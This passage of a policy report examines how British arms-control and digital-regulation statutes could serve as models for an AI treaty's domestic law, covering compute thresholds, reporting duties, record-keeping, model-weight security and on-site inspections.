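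The Convention's members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up the working group. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) treats the pledge as an unexpected political opening, but The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) found little substance in the speech. At the group's session in August 2026, the American delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification.

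By the end of that session, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5% of their report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But the group works by consensus, and states can abandon the agreed passages if the whole report fails. The Italian ambassador warned that the process "risks imploding". The group's last session opened on 7 December and was due to end on 11 December. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged it to reach consensus that week, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even if it does, the draft would only set up another group to discuss verification, subject to approval by a conference in 2027, so British law will not need a right of entry for biological inspectors soon.

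### What Britain added by itself

Five months after the protocol failed, and shortly after the anthrax attacks in the United States, Parliament passed the *Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001*, strengthening British controls without waiting for a treaty.

Later amendments to the 1974 Act made it an offence to transfer a biological agent, or arrange a transfer, if someone is likely to use it for a non-peaceful purpose and the supplier knows this or has reason to believe it. They also extended the ban to acts abroad by British nationals and by companies incorporated in Britain.

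An AI Act would need similar provisions, because a company in London can train a model on rented chips in Texas. The wording on acts abroad would cover that company but not an American subsidiary that did the same. The transfer offence would be harder to adapt. A developer that publishes its model weights supplies them to everyone who downloads them, and one of those people may well misuse them. If Parliament copied the 2001 wording, a jury might have to decide whether the developer had reason to believe that misuse was likely. An Act that stated whether publishing the weights is legal would be better.

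Part 7 of the 2001 Act covers laboratories that hold pathogens and toxins that Parliament listed in a schedule. The occupier must notify the Secretary of State before keeping or using any of them. The police can then demand details of security and a list of everyone with access, and people added later must normally wait 30 days before getting access. The police can order better security, and if the laboratory does not provide it, the Secretary of State can order the laboratory to dispose of the material. The Secretary of State can also bar a named person on grounds of national security, who can appeal to a special commission.

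Police officers have a standing right to enter these laboratories to assess security after giving two working days' notice. They do not need a warrant or any suspicion of a crime, and they can search the site, question whoever is in charge and bring other people with them. An occupier who breaks the rules without a reasonable excuse faces up to five years in prison.

Part 7 would be a good starting point for a law on the security of model weights. The law could require a company to notify the government before storing the weights of a listed model, name the staff who could copy them, and admit officials to check the safeguards. It would not need a treaty. The word "occupier" would be its weak point, because the owner of a data centre may not know which models its customers keep on its servers, whereas a laboratory generally knows what is in its freezers. An AI version would have to put the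 duty on whoever controls the weights as well as on whoever runs the building.

### Three ways to define what is banned

British law defines banned weapons and activities by their purpose, by a list or by an event. Each method has an obvious AI equivalent, though all the AI versions below are hypothetical.

| Method | Existing example | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Biological agents with no peaceful justification; chemicals not intended for "permitted purposes" | Developing a model with no peaceful justification |
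| List or number | The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules of chemicals; the pathogens listed for Part 7 | Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or keeping more than 16 unregistered H100 chips |
| Event | Causing a nuclear explosion, under the 1998 Act that is not yet in force | Starting a training run without a licence |

### Banning by purpose

The test in the 1974 Act is whether the agent has a peaceful justification. Section 2 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* uses a slightly different test, under which an object is not a chemical weapon if the person intends it only for permitted purposes. The court must consider the types and quantities involved when deciding what the person intended. Someone accused of possessing a chemical weapon also has a defence if they prove that they had no reason to suspect what it was.

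This method's great strength is that it covers weapons nobody has invented yet. For example, Novichok nerve agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules when attackers used one in Salisbury in March 2018. Prosecutors could still charge two suspects under the 1996 Act that September, more than a year before the Convention's members agreed to add Novichoks to the schedules. In 2001, Mahley objected to proposals to fix the meaning of the Biological Weapons Convention's terms, arguing that this could narrow the ban as technology changed.

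For AI, a purpose test would work against someone who built a model to design pathogens or attack power stations. It would hardly affect frontier developers, because a general-purpose model always has a peaceful justification. Its skills in virology, for example, can help to make a vaccine as well as a weapon.

Quantity would not help a court in an AI case either. Peaceful research needs only small amounts of anthrax, so a large stock is suspicious. But the largest quantities of computing are in ordinary commercial use, so a huge training run is very weak evidence of what the developer intends.

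A purpose test also does not address one of the main reasons for wanting a treaty. The draft treaty with the 10²⁴ limit is meant to stop even a company with good intentions from building a system it cannot control. Under the 1996 Act's test, that company would commit no offence.

### Banning by list or number

With a list, people know exactly what they may not do, and inspectors can check compliance without having to judge anyone's purpose. In chemical weapons law, the schedules mostly determine what companies must report, while the purpose test defines the crime. Part 7 similarly uses a list for its security duties, while the offence that carries a life sentence depends on the open definition in the 1974 Act.

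Nobody can usefully list dangerous AI models by name, because a developer could release a new one every month. Proposals therefore set numerical limits, which go out of date as training methods improve. Suppose better methods each year halve the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Today about 800 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month. Three years later, 100 H100s, which would fit in a shipping container, could produce an equally capable model in the same time. Training it would take 1.25 × 10²³ operations, well within a limit of 10²⁴.

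To keep the same models illegal, the government would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level. The draft treaty's exemption for clusters of 16 H100s would also become less safe. Such a cluster would need about four years to reach today's limit, but after those three years of progress it could train an equally capable model in about six months.

If the threshold were lowered, more universities and ordinary businesses would need permission for harmless work, since a threshold cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a large weather model. If the ban also covered keeping a model, as the 1974 Act covers retaining an agent, each reduction could make criminals of people who had legally downloaded one as soon as it took effect.

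A limit on the number of chips would be easier for inspectors to check, but it would also become outdated. New chips do more work than old ones, so the law would have to count them all in a common unit, such as the computing power of one H100. Counting chips also would not show what a company was doing with them.

Part 7 offers a reasonable model for updating an AI threshold. The Secretary of State can change the list of pathogens by order, but both Houses of Parliament must first approve the draft. Newly covered occupiers then have a month to notify the government. This process could work for a threshold that changed once a year, but it would be too slow for a sudden technical advance unless Parliament also allowed temporary emergency orders.

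### Banning by event

A nuclear explosion is about as clear an event as a law can ban. It has no ordinary civilian use for a court to weigh, and instruments can detect its shock waves and radioactive material from far away. Even so, the test ban treaty does not define "nuclear explosion", and the United States has accused Russia of conducting very low-yield tests.

The nearest AI equivalent is starting a training run without a licence. This has advantages over a purpose test. Prosecutors would not have to prove what the developer wanted the model for, and a company would know whether it had a licence. The offence would also happen before the model was finished, when officials could still stop the run.

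But from outside, a data centre that is training a model looks much like one that is serving customers, so inspectors would need the logs and monitoring equipment that verification researchers are still developing. The start of a training run is also hard to define, because developers carry out small experiments, pause and resume, and train existing models further. A company could present one large project as a series of small ones, unless the Act required all the computing that went into the same model to be counted together.

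The licence rule would also need a threshold, since otherwise a student would need government permission for a homework exercise. The event test therefore also faces the problem of cheaper training. The problem is somewhat easier to manage than under an outright ban, because the government can set a low licensing threshold and approve harmless runs quickly. Setting the threshold too low would mainly create extra paperwork.

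Combining the methods is probably the most promising approach, as British law already does for chemical and biological weapons. Parliament could make it a serious crime to build a model for mass harm, and a separate offence to start a large training run without a licence. Ministers could change the numerical threshold for a licence with Parliament's approval. Dangerous models that needed only a handful of chips would still escape the licensing rule, and for those the law would rely on police, warrants and suspicion, as the 1974 Act does.

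## Finding the sites and requiring information

A routine inspection compares a site with a declaration, so the government has to find the relevant companies and make them report before inspectors can do anything useful. Official business statistics would be little help to an AI authority, because data centres have no industrial classification of their own in Britain (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, *Data centres*, 2026). Under the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, the government deals with a similar problem by requiring companies to come forward and then sending them questions they must answer.

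### Making companies come forward

Section 23 of the Act lets the Secretary of State make regulations requiring people who fit a particular description to say so. The description can cover only people who are likely to receive a compulsory request for information, so ministers can't make a whole industry register as a precaution. They must also publicise the regulations where the people affected are likely to see them. A company that stays silent without a reasonable excuse can be fined.

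Under *The Chemical Weapons (Notification) Regulations 1996*, a company that handled more than a set amount of certain chemicals in the previous year must give written notice by 15 January of its name, its address and the address of every site it operates. A company that expects to exceed that amount next year must give written notice by 30 June. If it makes its plans after that date, it must give notice at least 45 days before production starts. It has 14 days to report a change of address.

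The regulations define a "plant site" as an area where all the plants are "under the same operational control". The duty therefore falls on whoever runs the plant, even if someone else owns the land. This duty, like Part 7's duty on the "occupier" of a laboratory, would work less well for a data centre, where one company may run the building and another the computers.

### Requiring information and records

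Section 22 is the main power for obtaining information. The Secretary of State can serve a notice on any person, requiring information that the Secretary of State has reasonable cause to believe the government needs for the purposes of the Convention. The Secretary of State doesn't have to suspect wrongdoing. The recipient could be a supplier or an importer as well as a manufacturer, and the notice can cover events before the Act came into force. The Secretary of State can also require someone to keep specified records, if these would make it easier to answer later questions.

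The notice comes with an online form. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) explain the version for companies that handle smaller amounts. These companies give the quantity of each chemical, break down their imports and exports by country, and name every British company that supplied or bought the chemicals. The department asks for these names so that it can find companies it has missed, such as a manufacturer's customer that has never registered.

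An AI authority could similarly ask chip sellers to name their customers. This might work better for chips, because so few companies make the most advanced ones. But resale and leasing would make the chips harder to trace, so each reseller would have to name its customers too.

If the Secretary of State has grounds to suspect that someone is committing or has committed an offence under the Act, section 21 allows a notice requiring that person to supply information that would help establish whether the suspicion is correct. The government needs this separate power because a section 22 notice must serve the purposes of the Convention, and investigating one person's suspected offence might not.

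A section 21 notice has two weaknesses that would matter for AI. Serving one warns the suspect, who could delete a model in seconds, so the police would often do better to get a search warrant. A notice also requires people to give information that may incriminate them, and section 21 has no rule on whether prosecutors can use that information at trial. In December 1996, eight months after the Act became law, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Saunders v United Kingdom* that prosecutors had breached a businessman's right to a fair trial by relying on answers that government inspectors had compelled him to give. An AI Act should include an express rule on whether prosecutors can use such answers.

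### What the Nuclear Safeguards Act adds

The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* uses much the same arrangement but improves on it in several ways. It implements Britain's Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than the basic safeguards agreement does. (Separate regulations cover the routine accounts of nuclear material.)

Section 3 lets ministers make people identify themselves to the ONR, give extra details and report changes in their circumstances. It covers people whose activities Britain must report to the IAEA and anyone else likely to hold relevant information. An AI equivalent could therefore cover a company that services chips but doesn't own any.

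Under section 2, the ONR can serve a notice requiring anyone to provide information that the ONR reasonably believes Britain must give the IAEA under the protocol. The notice also obliges the recipient to keep the records needed to comply. If the recipient discards them, a court must consider this when deciding whether the recipient had a reasonable excuse for not providing the information.

Section 2 also requires people to comply even if a contract or statute binds them to secrecy. The 1996 Act has no equally clear rule for someone answering a notice. An AI inspection law would need one, because cloud providers often promise their customers confidentiality and could otherwise argue that their contracts gave them a reasonable excuse for not answering. But a British Act cannot protect a company from punishment in another country. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars organisations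 from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. A company that received a British notice for such data would have to break one of the two laws, unless the treaty obliged China to give approval.

Section 2 also lets people volunteer information. An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement can tell the ONR about an undeclared activity if the engineer has reasonable cause to believe that Britain must report it. A similar provision would be valuable in an AI Act because detecting small hidden sites depends heavily on whistleblowers. Section 2 removes the secrecy obligation but does not protect the engineer's job, so an AI Act should also deal with dismissal.

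The 2000 Act also limits the information the IAEA can obtain. A notice requiring certain details about how nuclear facilities operate must set out the terms in which the agency identified the information it wants, and Britain must have agreed to those terms. AI companies would probably welcome a similar rule for questions about training methods, where an official could easily ask for more than the treaty requires.

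### How chemical reporting works in practice

The national authority for chemical weapons is a team in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. It contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the department's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The UK Government's report for 2017 put the number at about 400. These organisations include universities and government laboratories as well as companies.

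What they report depends on the chemical. Schedule 1 of the Convention covers nerve agents and other substances with very few peaceful uses. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals with more industrial uses, and companies often make those in Schedule 3 in large quantities. Another broad category, "discrete organic chemicals", includes most other carbon compounds. Plants that make these in bulk matter mainly because their owners might be able to convert them to weapons production. These plants are the closest parallel to a general-purpose data centre, since in both cases the concern is what the site could be used for.

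Britain has no minimum threshold for reporting Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, so a company that makes or imports even a few grams has to report them. The main exemption is for weak mixtures. However, the department's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* sets out thresholds for declaring a site to the OPCW and for inspecting it. For example, a company that uses any amount of thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can also be turned into mustard gas, must report it, and its figures go into a national total. Britain declares the individual site if it uses more than one tonne a year, and the OPCW may choose the site for a routine inspection if it uses more than 10 tonnes.

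The Convention's members agreed in 2002 to collect figures on smaller amounts, so that national totals would be more consistent. Britain extended the duty to notify the government in *The Chemical Weapons (Notification) (Amendment) Regulations 2004*, which took effect in October. But 281 organisations had already supplied the figures due by the end of March. Officials had presumably relied on section 22 notices. If so, this shows how much information a minister can collect under a general power before anyone writes detailed regulations.

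Britain must send the OPCW its figures for the past year within 90 days of the year's end. It must declare planned Schedule 1 activities at least 90 days before the year begins, and planned Schedule 2 and 3 activities at least 60 days before. In 2025 it met all of these deadlines, and sent the figures for 2024 on 18 March. The next table shows, for selected years, how many organisations submitted each kind of report on the previous year's activities.

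| Year of report | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Discrete organic chemicals | Smaller amounts, for national totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 9 | 14 | 153 | Not yet collected |
| 2004 | 11 | 12 | 142 | 281 |
| 2010 | 14 | 5 | 106 | 193 |
| 2013 | 19 | 5 | 93 | 291 |
| 2019 | 10 | 6 | 84 | 266 |
| 2025 | 9 | 0 | 66 | 253 |

The number of organisations declaring discrete organic chemicals has fallen by 57% since 1998, and nobody now makes enough of a Schedule 3 chemical to have to declare a site. Schedule 2 declarations doubled in the early 2010s but have since returned to their starting level. The annual report doesn't explain these trends. Plant closures are one likely cause, but companies could also have merged or cut production to just below the thresholds.

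The figures for smaller amounts rose by half between 2010 and 2013. The British chemical industry did not grow that fast, so the authority may have found companies it had previously missed. If so, dozens of companies had failed to report despite a legal duty to do so. The annual report does not estimate how many still fail to report, and a good record of meeting OPCW deadlines does not show how many there are.

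An AI authority, by contrast, would be building its register while the number of sites was growing quickly. Britain has about 2 gigawatts of data centre capacity and will need around 6 gigawatts by 2030, according to government estimates cited by Clark and colleagues, though most of that capacity does not run frontier AI.

### A reporting law for AI

No law or treaty requires reports of this kind for AI in Britain, so the following only sketches what regulations modelled on the chemical ones might require. Four groups would have to report, because each has information the others may lack.

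| Who must come forward | What they would report | Records they would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Operators of data centres above a set power capacity | Address, capacity and the names of tenants | Electricity readings, and equipment entering or leaving |
| Owners of more than 16 H100 chips or the equivalent | Number, type, serial numbers and location of chips, and any sales | Purchases, repairs and disposals |
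| Cloud providers that rent out large amounts of chip time | Each large customer's identity and the chip-hours supplied | Logs of which customer used which chips, and when |
| Developers planning a training run above the licensing threshold | Planned start date, sites and number of operations, then the actual total | Snapshots of the model, training data and code |

The figure of 16 H100s comes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It is equivalent to two standard AI servers, so the duty would apply to many universities and fairly small businesses. As with chemicals, the law could require only a short annual return from these owners and reserve detailed declarations and routine inspections for larger sites.

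The steps would need more care than the chemical ones, because ten owners with 900 chips each could all stay below a site threshold of 1,000 while contributing to one large training run. Even in the short return, owners would have to report who had used their chips, so that the authority could add up one customer's use across several owners.

Annual reports would also be too slow for training. A month-long run could start and finish between two January deadlines, and the developer could release the model before the authority heard of it. The 45-day rule in the 1996 regulations is a better precedent. Under a similar rule, a developer would give notice 45 days before a large run, report any big change of plan and confirm the total at the end. Proposed cyber security rules offer a faster model for emergencies. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)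 says they would require companies to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72.

### Which records survive

An inspector at a chemical plant can sometimes take a sample and find traces of what the plant made. Chips keep no traces of a training run once other work has overwritten their memory. If the developer also deletes its files, inspectors may have nothing to check its declaration against. Record-keeping is therefore even more important for AI than for chemicals, and the duty to keep records has to take effect before training begins.

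Electricity readings and logs of chip use take up little space, so companies could easily keep them for years. Snapshots of the model are much larger. A snapshot of a trillion-parameter model, with everything needed to resume training, takes up roughly 14 terabytes. Daily snapshots over a 30-day run would take up about 420 terabytes, which would fit on some 20 large hard drives.

Checking daily snapshots takes a lot of computing, because inspectors have to repeat the training between one snapshot and the next. If the run used 4,000 chips, repeating a day of it would take 96,000 chip-hours. With hourly snapshots, inspectors could test a segment with 4,000 chip-hours, but the developer would have to store about 10,000 terabytes.

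A drafter could avoid this with random selection. The developer would send the authority a digital fingerprint of each hourly snapshot during the run. The authority would then pick a few pairs of consecutive snapshots at random, and the developer would need to keep only those snapshots and the data and code used between them. A cheat would not know in advance which hours the inspectors would choose. The system would still depend on the developer using the same code and hardware settings when it repeated those hours of the run, and it would not reveal a run that the developer never reported.

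The snapshots should probably stay with the developer, because each contains a full copy of the model and a central archive would be a major target for spies. The authority would need only the fingerprints until it carried out a check.

Section 22(2) of the 1996 Act could be a basis for these duties, because it lets a minister specify which records a person must keep. On its own, the 2000 Act's automatic duty would come too late, since it starts only when someone receives a notice. An AI Act could use both, with regulations setting a standard retention period for everyone above the threshold and notices adding to it in particular cases. Three years might be sensible, because the chemical regulations already include a test of whether a site exceeded certain Schedule 2 limits in any of the previous three years.

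### When the landlord, the chip owner and the developer are different firms

Suppose a British landlord runs a data centre in Slough. A London cloud company has installed 4,000 H100s there and rents some to a developer in California with no office in Britain. A rule that put every duty on "the operator" would not work here, because all three companies operate something and none has all the relevant information.

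A data centre's landlord knows how much electricity a tenant uses, but may have no right to open the tenant's racks. The cloud company knows how many chips it has and when the developer used them, but has probably promised not to look at the developer's work. Only the developer knows what it trained. Each company should therefore report what it knows, and the authority should compare the reports.

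The landlord's figures provide a rough check on the cloud company. At about one kilowatt per chip, 4,000 busy H100s use 4 megawatts. If the company declared only 2,000 chips but the meter showed 4 megawatts, it would need to explain the difference. The check would be weaker if other equipment shared the meter or many chips were idle.

The cloud company's logs are a better check on the developer. Suppose they show that the developer rented a million chip-hours. At half the chips' theoretical speed, that is enough for about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer declared a run of 5 × 10²³ operations, that would account for about 278,000 chip-hours. The other 722,000 could supply 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is above the draft treaty's limit. There might be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or serving customers, but the authority would know to ask how those chip-hours were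 used.

The developer is in California, and a power to demand information from "any person" does not necessarily apply to foreign companies. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates major fraud and bribery, handed a notice to an officer of the American company KBR who had come to London for a meeting. Its statute let it demand documents from the person under investigation "or any other person". In 2021 the Supreme Court held that this did not cover documents held abroad by a foreign company that had never done business in Britain. The Court of Appeal later read the competition authority's powers more broadly in a case about BMW and Volkswagen, so the result depends on each statute's purpose and wording.

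Sections 22 and 23 of the 1996 Act do not expressly mention companies abroad. The Act's section on delivering notices lets officials post one to a company's registered or principal office, and does not expressly require that office to be in Britain. The equivalent section of the 2000 Act refers to an office "in the United Kingdom". Under both Acts, valid delivery does not settle whether the recipient has to answer. An AI Act meant to cover foreign developers should expressly require them to answer.

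Even clearly worded powers may be hard to enforce against a company with nothing to lose in Britain. The Online Safety Act 2023 expressly covers foreign services with links to Britain. In October 2025 Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information under the Act. 4chan, which had already sued Ofcom in an American court, refused to pay.

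The most promising approach is to put a condition on the company that has chips in Britain. The Act could ban a cloud provider from renting more than a set amount of chip time to a customer that has not registered with the authority and appointed a representative in Britain. The developer in California would have to register or rent chip time elsewhere. If the cloud company were foreign, the Act could ban the landlord from hosting its chips until the company registered.

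Developers who went elsewhere would escape British law, so the treaty would have to close the same gap in other countries. It should also specify which government declares a run that crosses borders. Otherwise, both governments might report it and inspectors would count it twice. The country with the chips could declare the chip-hours, and the developer's home country could declare the model. Inspectors could then match the two declarations.

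### Powers that digital regulators already hold

The chemical and nuclear Acts mostly require companies to provide information they already have or can look up. For AI, the authority might also need information that only a test can produce, such as whether a model will help a user make a nerve agent. British law already provides for this in areas outside arms control.

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can require an online service to obtain or generate information. It can also require the service to let officials watch remotely, in real time, as its algorithms run or as it carries out a test specified by Ofcom. Ofcom must give at least seven days' notice before remote viewing. An AI authority with this power could require a developer to run an agreed set of questions on a model while officials watch the answers arrive, without entering the developer's premises.

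The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a similar power over very large technology firms it has designated as having entrenched market power. The CMA can make such a firm perform a specified demonstration or test, collect information it would not otherwise collect, or change its usual conduct towards some users to see what happens. For AI, the last of these could mean turning off a safety filter for a group of test accounts, or giving the model a tool that ordinary customers don't have.

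These powers are a better model than section 22 for checking what an AI system can do, but they are less useful for checking what a company has hidden. Officials watching remotely would probably not notice if the developer substituted a safer model. Until confidential computing can rule out such a substitution, an authority would want inspectors on site for the most important tests.

Neither Act provides the power an AI treaty would need. The Online Safety Act covers services that people use, so it would not normally cover a model still in training. The 2024 Act applies to firms the CMA has designated because of their market power rather than the danger of their models. When the CMA designated Google's search business in October 2025, it included the AI-written summaries in search results but left out the Gemini assistant, a decision it kept under review.

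The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would require operators of large data centres to identify themselves, as part of bringing those sites under Britain's existing cyber security rules. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to take the Bill up again on 7 December. As introduced, it covers data centres with at least 1 megawatt of power available for computing equipment, or at least 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own business. It applies to operators and cloud companies "whether or not" they have an establishment in Britain, the kind of express wording that the Serious Fraud Office lacked.

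The UK Government's *Data centres* factsheet says that operators would have three months after designation to give Ofcom their name, address and contact details. Ofcom could then demand more information, interview staff and inspect premises. Overseeing the operators looks manageable, since ten of them earn 80% of the sector's revenue and control two-thirds of its working capacity. But far more companies rent space from them.

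For AI, the gap between the two power thresholds is a serious problem. At one kilowatt per chip, 1 megawatt powers about 1,000 H100s, which is close to the 800 that could reach the draft treaty's limit in a month. But a developer with its own 9-megawatt data centre would fall below the 10-megawatt threshold, and the Bill wouldn't treat it as a cloud provider because it would supply computing only to itself. Its roughly 9,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in less than three days. An AI Act therefore could not use the Bill's register unchanged, though ministers could bring such data centres into it by setting a lower threshold for sites that house AI chips.

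The Bill exempts small cloud companies, defined partly by staff numbers and turnover. This makes less sense for AI than for cyber security, where a small company's failure usually affects fewer customers, because an AI start-up with 20 employees and almost no revenue could own thousands of chips. The Bill also exempts data centres run by the intelligence services, so a treaty that included government computing would need separate arrangements for them.

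Ofcom would also be collecting information to protect data centres from attacks and breakdowns, so it probably could not use the same power to ask a landlord's tenants what models they had trained. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that in October 2026 the government proposed an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen, but this falls well short of compute accounting. The government also promised that information would be shared abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. To use Ofcom's register for declarations under an AI treaty, officials would therefore need separate permission from Parliament to send the information to the treaty organisation.

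## Authorising each inspection: the chemical weapons and nuclear test ban Acts

Once Britain has sent its declaration to the treaty body, inspectors need legal authority to enter the sites listed in the declaration. Section 25 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* provides this through an authorisation for each inspection.

### From the OPCW's notice to the site gate

The Act covers routine inspections, challenge inspections and "assistance inspections", in which the OPCW investigates an alleged chemical attack. Before any inspection, the OPCW's Director-General sends Britain a notice. Under the Convention, the notice gives the type of inspection, the site, the inspectors' names, and where and when they will enter the country. The government has an hour to acknowledge it.

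The Secretary of State "may" then issue an authorisation. It must describe the inspection area, state the type of inspection, and name the inspectors and the head of the in-country escort. For a challenge inspection, it must also name any observer, who represents the accusing state. Most of these details are in the OPCW's notice, so officials can prepare the document quickly.

Ministers can't use the naming requirement to choose inspectors. The OPCW sends every government a list of its inspectors in advance, and each government has 30 days to reject anyone on it. A government can also object later, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once Britain has received notice of an inspection, it can't ask for anyone to be removed from the inspection team.

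The UK National Authority (UKNA) telephones the company as soon as the notice arrives, according to its guide for businesses, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016). The inspectors land at one of six designated airports, where officials check their passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. Two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory at Porton Down usually accompany them to the site.

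The occupier can ask a member of the escort to show a copy of the authorisation. Section 25 doesn't require officials to warn the occupier beforehand, leave a copy or explain what the inspectors may do. These omissions hardly matter at a chemical plant, where the manager has usually had days to prepare. A data centre may have only a few people on site, and the person who meets the inspectors could work for the landlord or a security contractor. An AI Act should therefore require officials to send the authorisation in advance to every company whose equipment they plan to inspect, at least when the warning would not give a suspect time to destroy evidence.

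The Secretary of State can change the specified area more than once during the inspection. This is most useful in a challenge inspection, because the government and the inspectors may still be negotiating the boundary after the team has landed.

### Powers that come from the treaty

Section 25 defines the inspectors' powers by reference to the Convention's verification annex instead of listing them. The authorisation lets inspectors exercise whatever rights of "access, entry and unobstructed inspection" the annex gives them, and do anything else in the area that the annex entitles them to do in connection with the inspection. A plant manager would therefore have to consult the annex to find out, for example, whether inspectors can question staff.

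Part II of the annex sets out what inspectors can do on site. They can interview any of the site's staff, with a government representative present, and examine any records they consider relevant. They can ask for photographs and samples, but government or company representatives normally take them. Inspectors must not operate the plant themselves, but they can ask the site's representative to run a process, and the representative must do so "to the extent possible".

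As with the 1991 Act, this method prevents any mismatch between the statute and the treaty. If Parliament had written its own list and left out interviews, Britain would have promised the OPCW a right that British law did not provide. A list broader than the treaty's would have given inspectors more power than Britain had agreed to. The method also keeps the Act short, since Parliament did not have to repeat dozens of pages of procedure.

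The 1996 Act refers to the Convention's annex without reproducing it, whereas the 1991 Act printed the relevant parts of its protocol. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts 766 paragraphs in the Convention and its annexes. The annex is mostly about what governments must do, so the occupier has to work out its own duties from theirs and can face prosecution if it gets them wrong.

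Most companies probably rely on the UKNA's guide, which includes an instruction to set aside a lockable room for the inspectors and a list of the records to have ready. This is sensible, but the guide can't make the treaty's vague wording precise. "To the extent possible" may be good enough for two governments that expect to cooperate, but it would be much less satisfactory for an AI company deciding whether it could lawfully refuse to run the inspectors' test on its newest model.

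A drafter could keep the reference to the treaty and add a list of examples. The Act might provide that the inspectors' rights "include" identifying chips, reading usage logs, questioning engineers and having the company run specified software, so far as the treaty allows. It could also require ministers to publish the current treaty rules alongside the Act. Occupiers would then have a readable account of the inspectors' rights, and inspectors would keep any treaty right missing from the list.

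The 1991 version does not clearly allow inspectors to leave equipment behind, but the 1996 Act expressly covers the "maintenance, replacement or adjustment of any instrument", because the Convention provides for permanent monitoring devices at some sites. Similar words could cover a device that records a data centre's network traffic. However, each authorisation is for one inspection. If inspectors had to visit the device every week, and each visit counted as a new inspection, ministers would have to issue 52 authorisations a year for a single site.

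Inspections could also be expensive for the company. Section 28 lets the Secretary of State reimburse anyone's costs but does not require it. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, stopping 4,000 chips for 84 hours, the normal maximum for a challenge inspection, would cost about $670,000. An AI Act should probably specify who pays when inspectors stop a computation and find nothing wrong.

### The Convention's timetables

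The notice period depends on the chemicals at the site. The figures below come from the annex, except the Schedule 1 notice period and the times for discrete organic chemicals, which come from the UKNA's guide.

| Inspection | Minimum notice | Longest normal inspection | Limit on visits to one site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 facility | 24 hours before landing in Britain | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
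| Schedule 2 plant | 48 hours before reaching the site | 96 hours | Two a year |
| Schedule 3 plant | 120 hours before reaching the site | 24 hours | Two a year |
| Plant making discrete organic chemicals | 120 hours before reaching the site | 24 hours | Two a year |
| Challenge inspection of any site | 12 hours before landing in Britain | 84 hours | No fixed limit |

Inspectors and the host government can agree to extend these inspections. Schedule 3 and discrete organic chemical plants also share a national limit. A country can receive three inspections a year plus 5% of the number of sites it declares, up to a maximum of 20. Britain had 66 organisations in these categories in 2025, so if each declared one site, the limit was six. Under the same formula, a country with 100 declared data centres would receive at most eight routine inspections a year.

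For a challenge inspection, the accusing state sends its request to the Director-General and to the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 members. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members (31) vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accusing state nor the accused state can vote.

The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces the rest of the timetable. If the OPCW notified Britain at 6 a.m. on a Monday and the team landed at 6 p.m., Britain would have to start recording the vehicles leaving the site by 6 a.m. on Tuesday. By 6 p.m. on Tuesday, it would have to accept the perimeter that the accusing state had drawn, or propose another that enclosed all of it. The team would have to reach the perimeter by 6 a.m. on Wednesday.

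If the two sides still can't agree on a perimeter, they can negotiate for another 72 hours, after which Britain's proposal becomes final. By 6 a.m. on Saturday, five days after the first notice, Britain must let the inspectors into the area originally requested, where they can stay until 6 p.m. on the following Tuesday. The process is much faster at sites declared for Schedule 1, 2 or 3 chemicals, where inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and can enter after a briefing of up to three hours. The slower timetable applies to plants that make only discrete organic chemicals, which make up most of the sites Britain declares.

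While they wait, the inspectors can take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. Some of that land may belong to neighbours unconnected with the accusation, so the authorisation has to cover a larger area than the suspected site.

Five days is far too long for AI. A company could erase its logs in minutes, and the annex's exit checks would not stop it from sending a model elsewhere over the internet. Nor would they stop an employee from carrying the model out on a hard drive, because inspectors can't search people or private cars leaving the site. The draft AI treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website is stricter and provides for access within 24 hours and searches of people who leave. Even so, an AI treaty would need to require companies to preserve their data and record outgoing network traffic from the moment they learn of an inspection,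 and the implementing Act would have to make that requirement binding on them.

Inspectors would also need more than short notice. Ansari cites a framework with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The top level combines short-notice visits with hardware testing and continuous monitoring for deception, and the researchers who proposed the framework think this level is not yet feasible.

### How often inspectors come to Britain

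Britain received five routine inspections in 2025, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Three were at plants making discrete organic chemicals, and two were at Porton Down, where the government makes small quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes and destroys old chemical weapons. All five inspections ended with no unresolved issues.

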